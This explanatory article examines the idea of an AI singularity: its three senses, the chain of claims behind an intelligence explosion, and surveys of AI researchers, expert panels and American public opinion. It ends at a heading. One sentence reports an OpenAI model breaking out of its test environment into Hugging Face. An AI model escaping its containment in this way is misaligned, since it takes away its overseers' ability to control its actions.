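# Why an AI Singularity Is Widely Assumed: Expert and Public Expectation, Its History and Its Critics

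## What a singularity is, and what it means to presume one

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which technological progress, usually driven by artificial intelligence (AI), becomes too fast for people to predict or control. The idea dates from the middle of the twentieth century, and for decades it appeared mainly in science fiction and on internet forums. But in an August 2026 letter to investors, Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, wrote that the world had entered the singularity on January 1 and that the company had been "operating on that basis" ever since, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Welcome to the singularity*. Elon Musk had said much the same in January, as had Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, in July. Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that the singularity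 had begun that year. Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, spoke only of "the foothills".

Other well-informed people think this is fantasy. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls the claim that AI has already passed the best human experts "laughable". Many others neither defend the idea nor attack it. In *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of how people argue about the future of AI, Fisher and Severini (2025) describe a camp of "transformationalists" who largely take for granted that AI could soon match human intelligence and remake society. These views differ partly because people do not all have the same event in mind.

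### Three senses of the word

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of the term found in the literature, which fall into three main groups: accelerating change, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and an intelligence explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky had made the same division on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (2007) and given each sense a modest "core" claim and a bolder "strong" one.

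*Accelerating change* starts from the observation that technology speeds up its own development, so each period brings more change than the one before. The strong version adds that this growth follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so a forecaster can date what is coming. The futurist Ray Kurzweil did so in a 2005 book, predicting human-level machine intelligence around 2029 and a merger of people with computers around 2045 (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). Stripe's letter also belongs here, because it described a shift in long-term trends, including a sharp rise in the rate at which people start companies (Free Press Journal, *Stripe Tells Investors The Singularity Began On January 1*), and such a shift does not require a machine cleverer than a person.

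The *horizon* sense concerns what we can know about the future. Vernor Vinge, the science fiction author who gave the singularity its name, held that nobody can foresee a world in which minds greater than human ones determine what happens. Yudkowsky illustrates the strong version with chess: to know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, a person would have to play as well as it does. If the same holds for everything a superhuman mind might do, we cannot predict the future after its arrival, however fast or slowly that future unfolds.

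An *intelligence explosion* is a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, compressing years of progress into months or less. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual task also surpasses them at designing machines, so it can design a better machine, which can design a better one still, and so on. The philosopher David Chalmers treats this as the core meaning of "singularity" (Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*). He distinguishes it from a loose sense, in which rapid change has unpredictable consequences, and a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity.

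The strict usage rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of work by the designers, who are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers grants that physics forbids this, and Sandberg found few people, if any, who think infinite progress plausible. Critics who dismiss the singularity because nothing physical becomes infinite are therefore answering a claim that almost nobody makes.

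A person can accept one of the three senses and reject the others. Yudkowsky points out that in their strong forms they contradict each other. Someone who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099 is making predictions about a world that is unpredictable according to the horizon sense. That forecaster also assumes that much smarter chip designers would not change the pace of doubling, which believers in an intelligence explosion would reject.

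Superintelligence does not require acceleration either. In one of the models that Sandberg reviews, human intelligence stays at a constant level X while machine intelligence grows linearly, Y(t) = a + bt. The machines overtake people at t = (X − a)/b and keep improving at the same rate. The overtaking might still look sudden, because people notice differences near their own level far more readily than differences far below it. Conversely, economic growth could accelerate for decades because of better tools, without any machine redesigning itself.

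These distinctions resolve some apparent disagreements from 2026. In a speech published in *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) uses "singularity" to mean that AI drastically speeds up science and technology. He supports this with examples of such work: solutions to old mathematical problems, viruses that researchers designed with AI, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment. Earlier that year Anthropic, Clark's company, had written that recursive self-improvement, the mechanism of an intelligence explosion, "is not inevitable" (Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*). The two statements are compatible because Clark's definition is about acceleration, while Anthropic's caution was about recursive self-improvement.

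People who share a definition of the singularity can still disagree about whether it has begun. In *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*, Van Rooyen (2026) put Altman's claim to two South African experts, who agreed on the test but reached different conclusions. Some versions of the singularity are also harder to test than others. Kurzweil describes an unmistakable break, while Altman's 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* describes a gradual change that people absorb as routine. Quiroz-Gutierrez observes that, under Altman's version, each new thing AI can do may count as another sign of the singularity. It is hard to think of an ordinary year of progress that would count as evidence against it.

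### Four claims that travel together

Most of the serious argument is about the intelligence explosion, which involves four separate claims: that human-level AI is possible, that people will build it, that superintelligence will follow, and that it will follow quickly.

The most common term for human-level AI is *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Definitions vary, and Fisher and Severini deliberately leave theirs loose. Surveys of AI researchers use two more precise terms. *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Full automation of labour* (FAOL) is reached when people could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both describe what is feasible, whether or not employers have adopted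 it. *Superintelligence* is well beyond all of these, and means AI far better than the best people in nearly every field. Chalmers suggests a gap between it and humans at least as wide as the one between the most intelligent human and a mouse.

Each of the four claims can be false even if the ones before it are true. Some philosophers, such as John Searle, who tied intelligence to biology, deny that human-level AI is possible. If it is possible, war, a ban or loss of interest could still prevent it. Chalmers calls such things "defeaters" and makes an exception for them in every step of his argument. Superintelligence then requires that a machine slightly better than people at designing AI can lead to one that is vastly better. That might not happen if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

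Accounts of the singularity also differ on speed. Chalmers says "within decades" for each step after human-level AI, while noting that some enthusiasts would say days. Sandberg adds that a takeoff, however fast, might happen in one project or across the whole economy.

People disagree about which steps toward a singularity will happen, and when. Shivam records Huang saying in March 2026 that AGI had, in effect, already arrived, but Huang dismisses the idea of a singularity. Marcus accepts that superintelligence may come some day, though probably not this decade, and doubts there will be a single moment that our descendants can identify. In 2010, Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at more than one-half, but said he would be surprised if it came within three decades.

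Treating the four steps as one also inflates confidence, because a reader who finds each step likely can accept a conclusion that is improbable by the reader's own estimates. The probability of the whole chain is the product of four probabilities: that human-level AI is possible, that people build it if it is possible, that superintelligence follows if they do, and that it follows fast if it follows at all. If these were, for illustration, 90, 80, 70 and 60 percent, each step would be more likely than not, but the whole chain would have a probability of about 30 percent.

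Whether an explosion would be a disaster is another question. *The singularity: overview and framework* (Danaher, 2012) separates an "explosion thesis", an "unfriendliness thesis" and an "inevitability thesis", because each has its own arguments.

### Possible, probable, presumed

Claiming that a singularity is possible requires very little support. The philosopher Vincent Müller argues that even someone who thinks it unlikely could be wrong, and that the stakes are high enough to justify discussing it even if its probability is very low (Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*). Claiming that it is probable requires more, because other people must be able to inspect the grounds. To *presume* a singularity is to use it as a premise without giving grounds for it or saying what would count against it.

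To presume a singularity is to take it as given without arguing for it, which is different from being confident that it will happen. Fisher and Severini divide believers by confidence into "strong" ones, who think the transformation inevitable, and "weak" ones, who think it likely. Kurzweil is about as certain as anyone has been, and has called the singularity our "destiny", but he argues for it at book length from an explicit law of growth and gives dates that will prove right or wrong. An economist who says that AGI will probably arrive in the 2030s, and moves straight on to what this means for pensions, is less certain than Kurzweil but presumes much more.

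Presuming something without arguing for it is not always a fault. Planners routinely adopt assumptions, and an author may have made the case elsewhere. The Collisons, who called the singularity a "fuzzy and perhaps overworked" term in the same letter, may have been making little more than a planning assumption. It becomes a problem when people later treat a premise adopted for convenience as a finding.

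Four questions help to tell whether a given text presumes a singularity:

1. Does the author state the premises? A definition is not enough. Yudkowsky objects to one old definition, which made the singularity the moment when technology develops at its fastest, on exactly this ground: nothing leads up to it and nothing follows from it.
2. Does the author give a probability, or at least a range?
3. Does the author consider other outcomes, such as a plateau, a slow climb or a decision to stop?
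4. Does the author say what would change his or her mind?

Chalmers does well on all four. He numbers his premises, gives a credence and lists defeaters. He is less direct on the last question, but he sets out the argument so that an opponent can see which premise to deny and what denying it would commit them to. Altman's podcast remark that we are "now, like, in the singularity" does badly on all four, and Marcus complains that none of the executives who made such claims has defined the term. The questions apply to texts rather than people, since Altman was more careful in his 2025 essay, where he wrote of a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and, as Shivam notes, distinguished it from a system that rewrites its own code unaided.

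They apply to sceptics as well. Anyone who calls the singularity "made up" without giving reasons has presumed its absence. Marcus does better, because he explains why AI does not meet several definitions and names ten tasks that AGI ought to be able to do. By his count in July 2026, AI could do no more than two. One of the ten is to make scientific discoveries of Nobel quality, and in October OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers by an unreleased model, addressing more than 370 outstanding problems. Those papers may not change his count, but results of that kind could, and Marcus deserves credit for making a list that can be checked against them.

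### Why people believe it, and whether it is true

Many critics explain why people hold the belief instead of addressing whether it is true. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, said that Musk and the people at OpenAI and Anthropic were "talking nonsense just to keep the hype afloat" (Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*). Even if Crowcroft is right about the motive, the claim could still be true, since people can have commercial reasons for saying something true. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for the mistake of judging whether a belief is true by its origin.

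Anyone can make the same move, which is one reason to distrust it. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who dismisses people worried about AI as naive ideologues or self-interested opportunists. They also report that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most eminent people worried about AI, traced his own concern to being "mildly depressed". If causes of this kind could refute a belief, they would refute both hope and fear about AI. They cannot vindicate a belief either, since one that spreads because clever people share it, or because it attracts money, may be true or false.

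An explanation can, however, take away a reason for believing. Suppose someone expects a singularity only because an executive says it is coming. The listener should multiply the prior odds of a singularity by how much likelier the executive would be to say so if it were true than if it were false. If the executive would say it either way, that ratio is 1, so the odds don't change and the statement isn't evidence for or against a singularity.

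The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science that from any point on an exponential curve, the way ahead looks impossibly steep and the way behind looks flat. People would have had that impression in 1996 too, so feeling in 2026 that the present is a turning point is no sign that anything special has begun.

Crowcroft also makes arguments that would need an answer even if every executive in the industry were sincere. In July an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and some people took this as a sign of the singularity. Crowcroft blames poor network security, and adds that using tools to make better tools dates back to flint tools.

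## What surveys of AI researchers show

Most of the people who announced in 2026 that the singularity had begun run companies that sell AI or depend on it. The wider research community may think differently. The longest record of its views comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has surveyed published AI researchers four times with nearly the same questions. They cover when machines will match people at everything, how fast technology will advance after that, and whether the argument for an intelligence explosion holds up.

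### Four rounds of one survey

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. It added four more venues for the 2023 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI Impacts collected about 21,800 names for that survey and found email addresses for 20,066. AI Impacts sent each of these people an invitation, several reminders and an offer of $50, and 2,778 answered at least one question.

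AI Impacts published the results of the fourth round in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, but the researchers gave their answers in December 2024. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio.hu, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

The table gives the year in which the researchers' combined forecast reaches a 50 percent chance. HLMI concerns every task, and FAOL every occupation.

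| Answers given | Researchers | Response rate | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

In 2016, surveyed researchers gave even odds of HLMI within 45 years, and by the end of 2024 that had fallen to 18 years. Most of the change came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the period in which OpenAI launched ChatGPT. In the previous six years, the even-odds date had moved by only one year. The new venues do not explain the jump, because the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held much the same views as the rest. A date in the 2040s is also not new, since *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) had already reported even odds for 2040–2050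 from an earlier, smaller poll.

These dates are not years on which researchers agree. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, for example a 10 percent chance by 2030, 50 percent by 2050 and 90 percent by 2100. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve Fᵢ(t) through them, which stands for the probability that respondent i gives to the milestone by year t. It then averages the curves of all n respondents,

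F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n,

and reports the year in which F(t) reaches 0.5. Suppose that half of the researchers were certain of 2035 and the other half were certain of 2135. The average would then stand at 50 percent for the whole century in between, and a handful of people changing their minds could shift the headline date by a hundred years. Real opinions are less polarised than that, but they do vary widely. The combined forecast from October 2023 already gave HLMI a 10 percent chance by 2027.

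### The same event, half a century later

The dates for HLMI and FAOL were 69 years apart in October 2023 and 56 years apart in December 2024. They ought to be close together, because occupations consist of tasks, and if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation could be left over. Differences between respondents can't explain the gap, because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random.

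Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. If both descriptions refer to the same event, the gap is a framing effect, meaning that people answer differently because of wording that should not matter. Only respondents who got the HLMI question were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those who got the FAOL question had first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. These earlier questions seem the more likely explanation, because someone who has just tried to picture a machine performing surgery has a specific obstacle in mind, whereas "every task" is abstract.

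The wording of the HLMI question had a similar but smaller effect. AI Impacts asked half the respondents by what year HLMI would have a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of arriving. It asked the other half how likely HLMI was to arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. In 2023, the first group's answers implied a 50 percent chance within 17 years, while the second group's implied a 50 percent chance within 34 years.

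Few researchers seem to have a settled view about when machines will overtake people, since the dates they give depend on how the question is framed. Only 7.6 percent of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI, so many of the others probably worked out an answer while filling in the survey. Grace and colleagues take the framing effects as a sign that even the combined answer to any one question is not an accurate guide.

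The surveys are better evidence of how researchers' expectations changed than of what those expectations were at any one time. The wording stayed almost the same, so any distortion it causes should mostly cancel out when comparing rounds. On that basis, after 2022 researchers really did come to expect human-level machines sooner, since the HLMI and FAOL dates both moved earlier in 2023 and again in 2024. There was no such trend between 2016 and 2022, when the HLMI date barely changed and the FAOL date moved later by 28 years. Respondents in the later rounds expected 15 of the 18 narrower tasks that AI Impacts asked about in 2016 to take longer than the 2016 respondents had expected.

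*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, AI Impacts' reanalysis of the 2023 answers, found that the HLMI forecast had been reported far more widely than the later FAOL forecast. It merges the two questions and takes the median of the respondents' curves instead of the mean, which gives a 50% chance by 2073. That figure is not clearly more accurate than the others, but anyone who cites 2047 as the researchers' forecast is using the earlier of two answers from the same survey.

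### Would an explosion follow?

HLMI and FAOL are about reaching human level. AI Impacts also asked three questions about what would happen next, each to a random part of the sample.

For the first question, respondents read an argument and say how likely they think it is to be "broadly correct". The argument is that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, better AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself. In less than five years, this loop could make technology advance more than ten times as fast. The table gives the answers from 2016, published in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and those of the 299 researchers who got the question in 2023, published in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

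| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | 2016 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% | 23% |

In both years, 29 percent of respondents thought the argument likely or quite likely to be right, and about half thought it was probably wrong. With 299 answers, chance alone can shift these shares by about five percentage points, so the small differences between the columns are not meaningful.

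Between the two rounds, the date by which researchers gave HLMI even odds moved 14 years closer, and AI went from a specialist subject to a product with a mass audience. Yet researchers were no more inclined than before to think that human-level machines would set off an intelligence explosion. Seeing AI improve evidently does not by itself lead to that belief, which depends on a view about how research speeds up or slows down once machines do it. Nothing that happened between 2016 and 2023 tested that view directly.

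Even the 29 percent were not predicting a singularity. The argument starts from the assumption that AI already does nearly all research, and its conclusion is only that the loop could then make progress ten times as fast. A person can accept the argument and still doubt that AI will ever do nearly all research.

The second question, which is closer to a forecast, asks respondents to assume that HLMI exists and estimate the chance that machine intelligence will then dramatically speed up global technological improvement, for example tenfold. Among 298 researchers, the median answer was 20 percent within two years of HLMI and 80 percent within thirty years. So the typical respondent thinks human-level machines will probably lead to what could be called a "singularity", in the sense of accelerating change, but doubts that it will come at once.

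Many researchers feel that progress has already sped up. In 2023, 60 percent said progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time in it, and 17 percent said it had been faster in the first half.

The third question asks for the chance of machine intelligence that is vastly better than humans at all professions, again assuming that HLMI exists. The median answers from the 282 respondents were 10 percent within two years and 60 percent within thirty. "Vastly better" can mean either vastly more capable or vastly cheaper, so a machine as good as a competent lawyer at a thousandth of the price would count for law. The 60 percent figure therefore probably overstates how likely researchers think superintelligence is in the usual sense, which concerns only ability. Even under this broader definition, the median estimate for superintelligence within two years of HLMI was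 only 10 percent.

Both forecasts are also conditional on HLMI arriving. A person might give HLMI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2047 and, whenever it arrives, a 10 percent chance that vastly better machines follow within two years. The chance that HLMI arrives by 2047 and vastly better machines follow within two years is then 5 percent. If the person gives a 60 percent chance that they follow within thirty years, the combined chance is 30 percent. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion overall but gave the possibility substantial credence.

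### Who answers, and who does not

In 2023, 85 percent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted did not respond to its survey. If all of them rejected the explosion argument, about 4 percent of all invited researchers (0.15 × 29) would find it likely, and if all of them accepted it, about 89 percent would. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey's answers alone cannot rule out anything between them. Statisticians call the error that arises when respondents and non-respondents differ in opinion *non-response bias*. Critics have emphasized this bias mainly because of a different result, the median 5 percent chance that 2023 respondents gave to human extinction or a similar disaster. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey may have leaned toward alarm.

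Grace answered the critics in October 2025, in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. Some of the criticism was mistaken. One question had only 299 answers from a survey of 2,778 people because AI Impacts showed it to only a fraction of them, not because nearly everyone else skipped it. On average, 96 percent of those who saw a question answered it, and 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it. People who disliked the subject therefore did not leave in large numbers after seeing what it was.

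They could still have ignored the invitation. Grace replies that it gave them little information on which to base that decision, since it described the topic only as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. About 15 percent of those who opened the survey and looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only the first three pages. In 2022 AI Impacts also sent invitations with different logos and affiliations, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is well known for its warnings about AI. The logos did not systematically affect the response rate, although Grace says this was not a careful experiment.

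AI Impacts then looked up public information about the people who had not answered. Women responded at about 66 percent of the average rate, and authors with more than 1,000 citations at 69 percent. People with an undergraduate degree from Asia responded at 84 percent of the average rate. This last group tended to expect HLMI sooner, so a balanced sample would have produced a slightly earlier date.

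If people who worry about AI were more likely to take part, leaving them out should lower the estimates of risk. In the strongest check for this bias, AI Impacts looked only at respondents who had given the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines "a little" thought or less. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was the same 5 percent.

This is a good defence of the result that critics attacked, but it applies only partly to the intelligence explosion. The vague invitation and the low dropout rate reduce bias equally on every question, whereas the test that removed the enthusiasts checked only the risk figure. People who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines might hold firmer views about an explosion, in either direction, than people who had not. These checks also cannot detect researchers who delete the email because they consider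 forecasting the future of AI a waste of time. Grace concedes that some people refuse because of their opinions, perhaps around 10 percent of non-respondents, based on a tiny informal poll. She lists the remaining bias among the survey's real weaknesses and suggests paying some people far more than $50 to see whether their answers differ.

A response rate of 15 percent is not unusual for a survey of this size. One analysis that AI Impacts cites implies a rate of about 10 percent for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people, and another recent survey of AI researchers got 4 percent. But AI Impacts' own rate has fallen in every round. According to Portfolio.hu, the survey's authors acknowledge that the 2024 sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the six venues.

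Researchers at AI companies may well expect faster progress. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic surveyed its own staff, 91 percent said AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then. If that work includes AI research, this is close to the starting point of the intelligence explosion argument. But not all of Anthropic's staff are researchers, and people who expect little from AI are less likely to take a job there. The staff may know more than outside academics about what is coming, but they also have more reason to believe in it, and a survey cannot separate the two influences.

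### What other groups of experts expect

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for its March 2025 report on the future of AI research. About three-quarters thought that scaling up the approaches of the time was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was only about those approaches, so someone who expected new methods to produce AGI within ten years could still answer "very unlikely". People nevertheless often cite the result as a vote against AGI. The answers also reflect opinions about the AI of early 2025, and companies have since changed both their models and their training methods.

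The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports answers the panel gave between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050. The superforecasters gave the same median probability and a median year of 2047.

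The 2050 date is conditional, so quoting it alone makes AGI look closer than the experts think. A forecaster who held both median views would give AGI a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), and a 50 percent chance by some year between 2050 and 2065.

The panel's date for AGI is also later than the 2042 that AI Impacts' respondents gave for HLMI. This is odd, because the institute's AGI is easier to achieve than HLMI: it leaves out physical work and can cost more than a human worker. The panel also answered about sixteen months later, after a period of rapid progress. Its date may be later because it includes economists and policy researchers, who may expect more obstacles, or because its members had to predict when their colleagues would agree that AGI exists, which could happen some time after it is built. Whatever the reason, choosing a different group and a different question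 again moved the date by more than recent events have.

The panel's closest approach to the singularity is a question about AI's effect on society by 2040. The experts rated it on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a level 7 technology, electricity is level 8, agriculture is level 9 and the rise of humans is level 10. On average they gave AI a 35 percent chance of reaching level 8, 24 percent for level 9 and 11 percent for level 10. Among members who had also answered in the summer of 2025, the experts' average expected level had gone up from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. So the experts' most common expectation was another electricity, with about one chance in nine of something comparable to the arrival of our species. (An earlier and much-quoted figure of 23 percent for "rapid" AI progress by 2030 was a guess at how many panelists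 would choose that description, as Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* now makes clear.)

Experts disagree widely around these averages. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that when the institute asked experts in 2025 whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, a quarter put the chance at 81 percent or more and another quarter at 30 percent or less. Each of these famous mathematical problems carries a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, more than a decade before that deadline, OpenAI published a solution that AI agents had found to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, as Live Science reported.

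AI Impacts' respondents made a similar mistake. In 2023 they expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could produce publishable mathematical theorems, but by autumn 2026 it was producing hundreds of such theorems. The panel's forecasts for software were better but still too slow. In spring 2026, its experts' median forecast was that by the end of the year the best model would complete, with 80 percent reliability, tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours.

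A computer can check answers in mathematics and programming, so researchers may have been less wrong about surgery or plumbing. Still, the errors suggest that the dates forecast in 2023 and 2024 are more likely too late than too early for the kinds of work that make up most AI research. They are weaker evidence about whether an intelligence explosion would follow.

A more recent poll provides much weaker evidence. Between October 1 and 9, 2026, the news site Cybernews ran an online survey of 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI, including papers without peer review. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22 percent said AGI already existed and another 24 percent expected it within two years, while 52 percent thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. Even if the sample had been random, the 22 percent figure could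 be off by eight percentage points because so few people were surveyed.

Some respondents also seem to have read the questions loosely. Cybernews described recursive self-improvement as a process in which a system helps to create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human help. About 26 percent said this already existed, more than said so of AGI, and only 6 percent said superintelligence did. Many of the 26 percent may have been thinking of AI that writes code for its successor under human direction, which is common but falls well short of the definition. The poll is some evidence that "it has already happened" is no longer a fringe answer among researchers, but it is not evidence of how common that answer is.

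### Which of the four claims researchers share

Researchers are close to agreement on the first of the four claims behind an intelligence explosion, that human-level AI is possible, but not on the other three. In the Cybernews poll, 4 percent said that AGI could never exist. The poll is poor evidence for exact shares, but if many researchers held that view, it would have shown up even there. AI Impacts' respondents disagree much more about when machines will be able to do everything people do than about whether they ever will.

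The surveys are less informative than they seem about the second claim, that people will build it. AI Impacts tells respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and its HLMI question also tells them to assume that nothing seriously disrupts science. This wording rules out Chalmers's defeaters, such as a war or a ban. The Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel no such instruction and asked about a product on the market. The panel's 80 percent figure is therefore the better guide, and it indicates that most experts accept the claim with some reservations.

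The third claim, that superintelligence will follow, has tentative majority support. The median researcher in 2023 thought it somewhat more likely than not that machines vastly better or vastly cheaper than people would arrive within thirty years of HLMI. If the question had covered only vastly better machines, the median probability would presumably have been lower, possibly below one-half.

AI researchers generally expect human-level machines this century, but they disagree about how fast AI would improve after that. Most consider a jump to superintelligence within two years of HLMI improbable. When AI Impacts asked in October 2023 about the argument for a rapid feedback loop, 29 percent found it likely, 24 percent called it a toss-up and 47 percent found it unlikely. These results don't support the claim that researchers as a group expect an intelligence explosion.

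## What the public expects

Pollsters rarely ask people whether they expect a singularity, but they do ask about its parts: machines as capable as people, machines far more capable, and machines that nobody can control. Many more polls ask whether people are worried about AI. Journalists often report the answers as if they were forecasts, although people can worry about something they think unlikely or be calm about something they think certain.

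### American forecasts since 2018

The baseline is a survey of 2,000 American adults that YouGov conducted in June 2018 for Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It defined high-level machine intelligence as machines that do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today" better than the median person. The surveys of researchers set a higher bar, requiring machines to do every task both better and more cheaply. The public's median answers were a 54 percent chance by 2028, 70 percent by 2038 and 88 percent by 2068. Using AI Impacts' method to combine the answers, Zhang and Dafoe found a 50 percent chance by 2026, 35 years earlier than researchers had estimated in 2016.

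The easier definition may explain part of that difference. Zhang and Dafoe doubt that it matters much, because a 2017 pilot survey produced similarly early dates with another definition. But the pilot's definition, AI with the intelligence of "an average human being", was also undemanding, so the result doesn't show whether a stricter definition would have produced later dates.

The 54 percent figure that others quote is also odd, because probably no respondent chose it. Elsewhere in the survey, respondents chose among seven ranges of probability, which the researchers converted to 2.5, 12.5, 30, 50, 70, 87.5 and 97.5 percent. The quartiles they report for machine intelligence match these values, so this question probably used the same ranges. The average answer was 54 percent, and Zhang and Dafoe assigned it to everyone who said "I don't know", so the median respondent was apparently one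 of them. Without these people, the median would be either 50 or 70 percent, which is still an early forecast.

*What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports polls by the firm Public First that asked Americans when an AI "that is as smart as a human" was likely to be first developed. In May 2024, 55 percent said by the end of the 2030s, compared with 56 percent a year earlier. That share barely changed while the share of people who had used ChatGPT several times rose from 20 to 35 percent.

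The 55 percent probably includes the 28 percent of the sample who thought that AI as smart as a human already existed. If so, only about 27 percent of Americans expected it to arrive between 2024 and 2039. People also disagreed about what "smart" means. More than 40 percent said that an AI would have to feel emotions to be as smart as a human, a requirement found in no survey of researchers.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, reported in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) that 49 percent of American adults expected "expert-level" AI within two years and 49 percent expected "superhuman" AI within five. The institute describes the first group as a majority, although 49 percent is slightly less than half.

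For its report *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 adults online between September 29 and October 5, 2025. It defined expert-level AI as autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, such as running a research project from start to finish. It defined superhuman AI as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks, including the design of better AI. Of those questioned, 75 percent thought people would eventually develop expert-level AI, and 67 percent thought they would eventually develop superhuman AI.

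The poll also covered the intelligence explosion. Respondents read that many AI researchers believe the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take "months or even weeks", because the systems could speed up their own improvement. Bryson Gillette reports that few respondents nevertheless thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI. This is probably the survey's most reliable result, because the wording favored the opposite answer.

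Three weeks later, YouGov polled 1,770 adults for Yahoo, and 61 percent called it somewhat or very likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence", according to Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025). If the two samples held the same views, at least 28 percent of Americans (67 + 61 − 100) would have to believe both that people will build superhuman AI and that AI will probably never surpass human intelligence. The margins of error, ±3.1 points in the Yahoo/YouGov (2025) poll and ±2.2 in the other, are far too small to explain that overlap.

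These expectations also seem to have little effect on how people see their own lives. If half of American adults seriously expected machines as good as skilled experts by late 2027, many workers ought to fear for their jobs. Yet in March 2026 only 30 percent of employed adults were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), although 70 percent of all adults thought that AI would reduce the number of jobs. Some workers may do manual work that expert-level AI would not threaten, or expect employers to adopt AI slowly. But the low level of concern suggests that many people gave the pollsters a date without considering what it would mean for them.

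### A Swedish study of belief and timing

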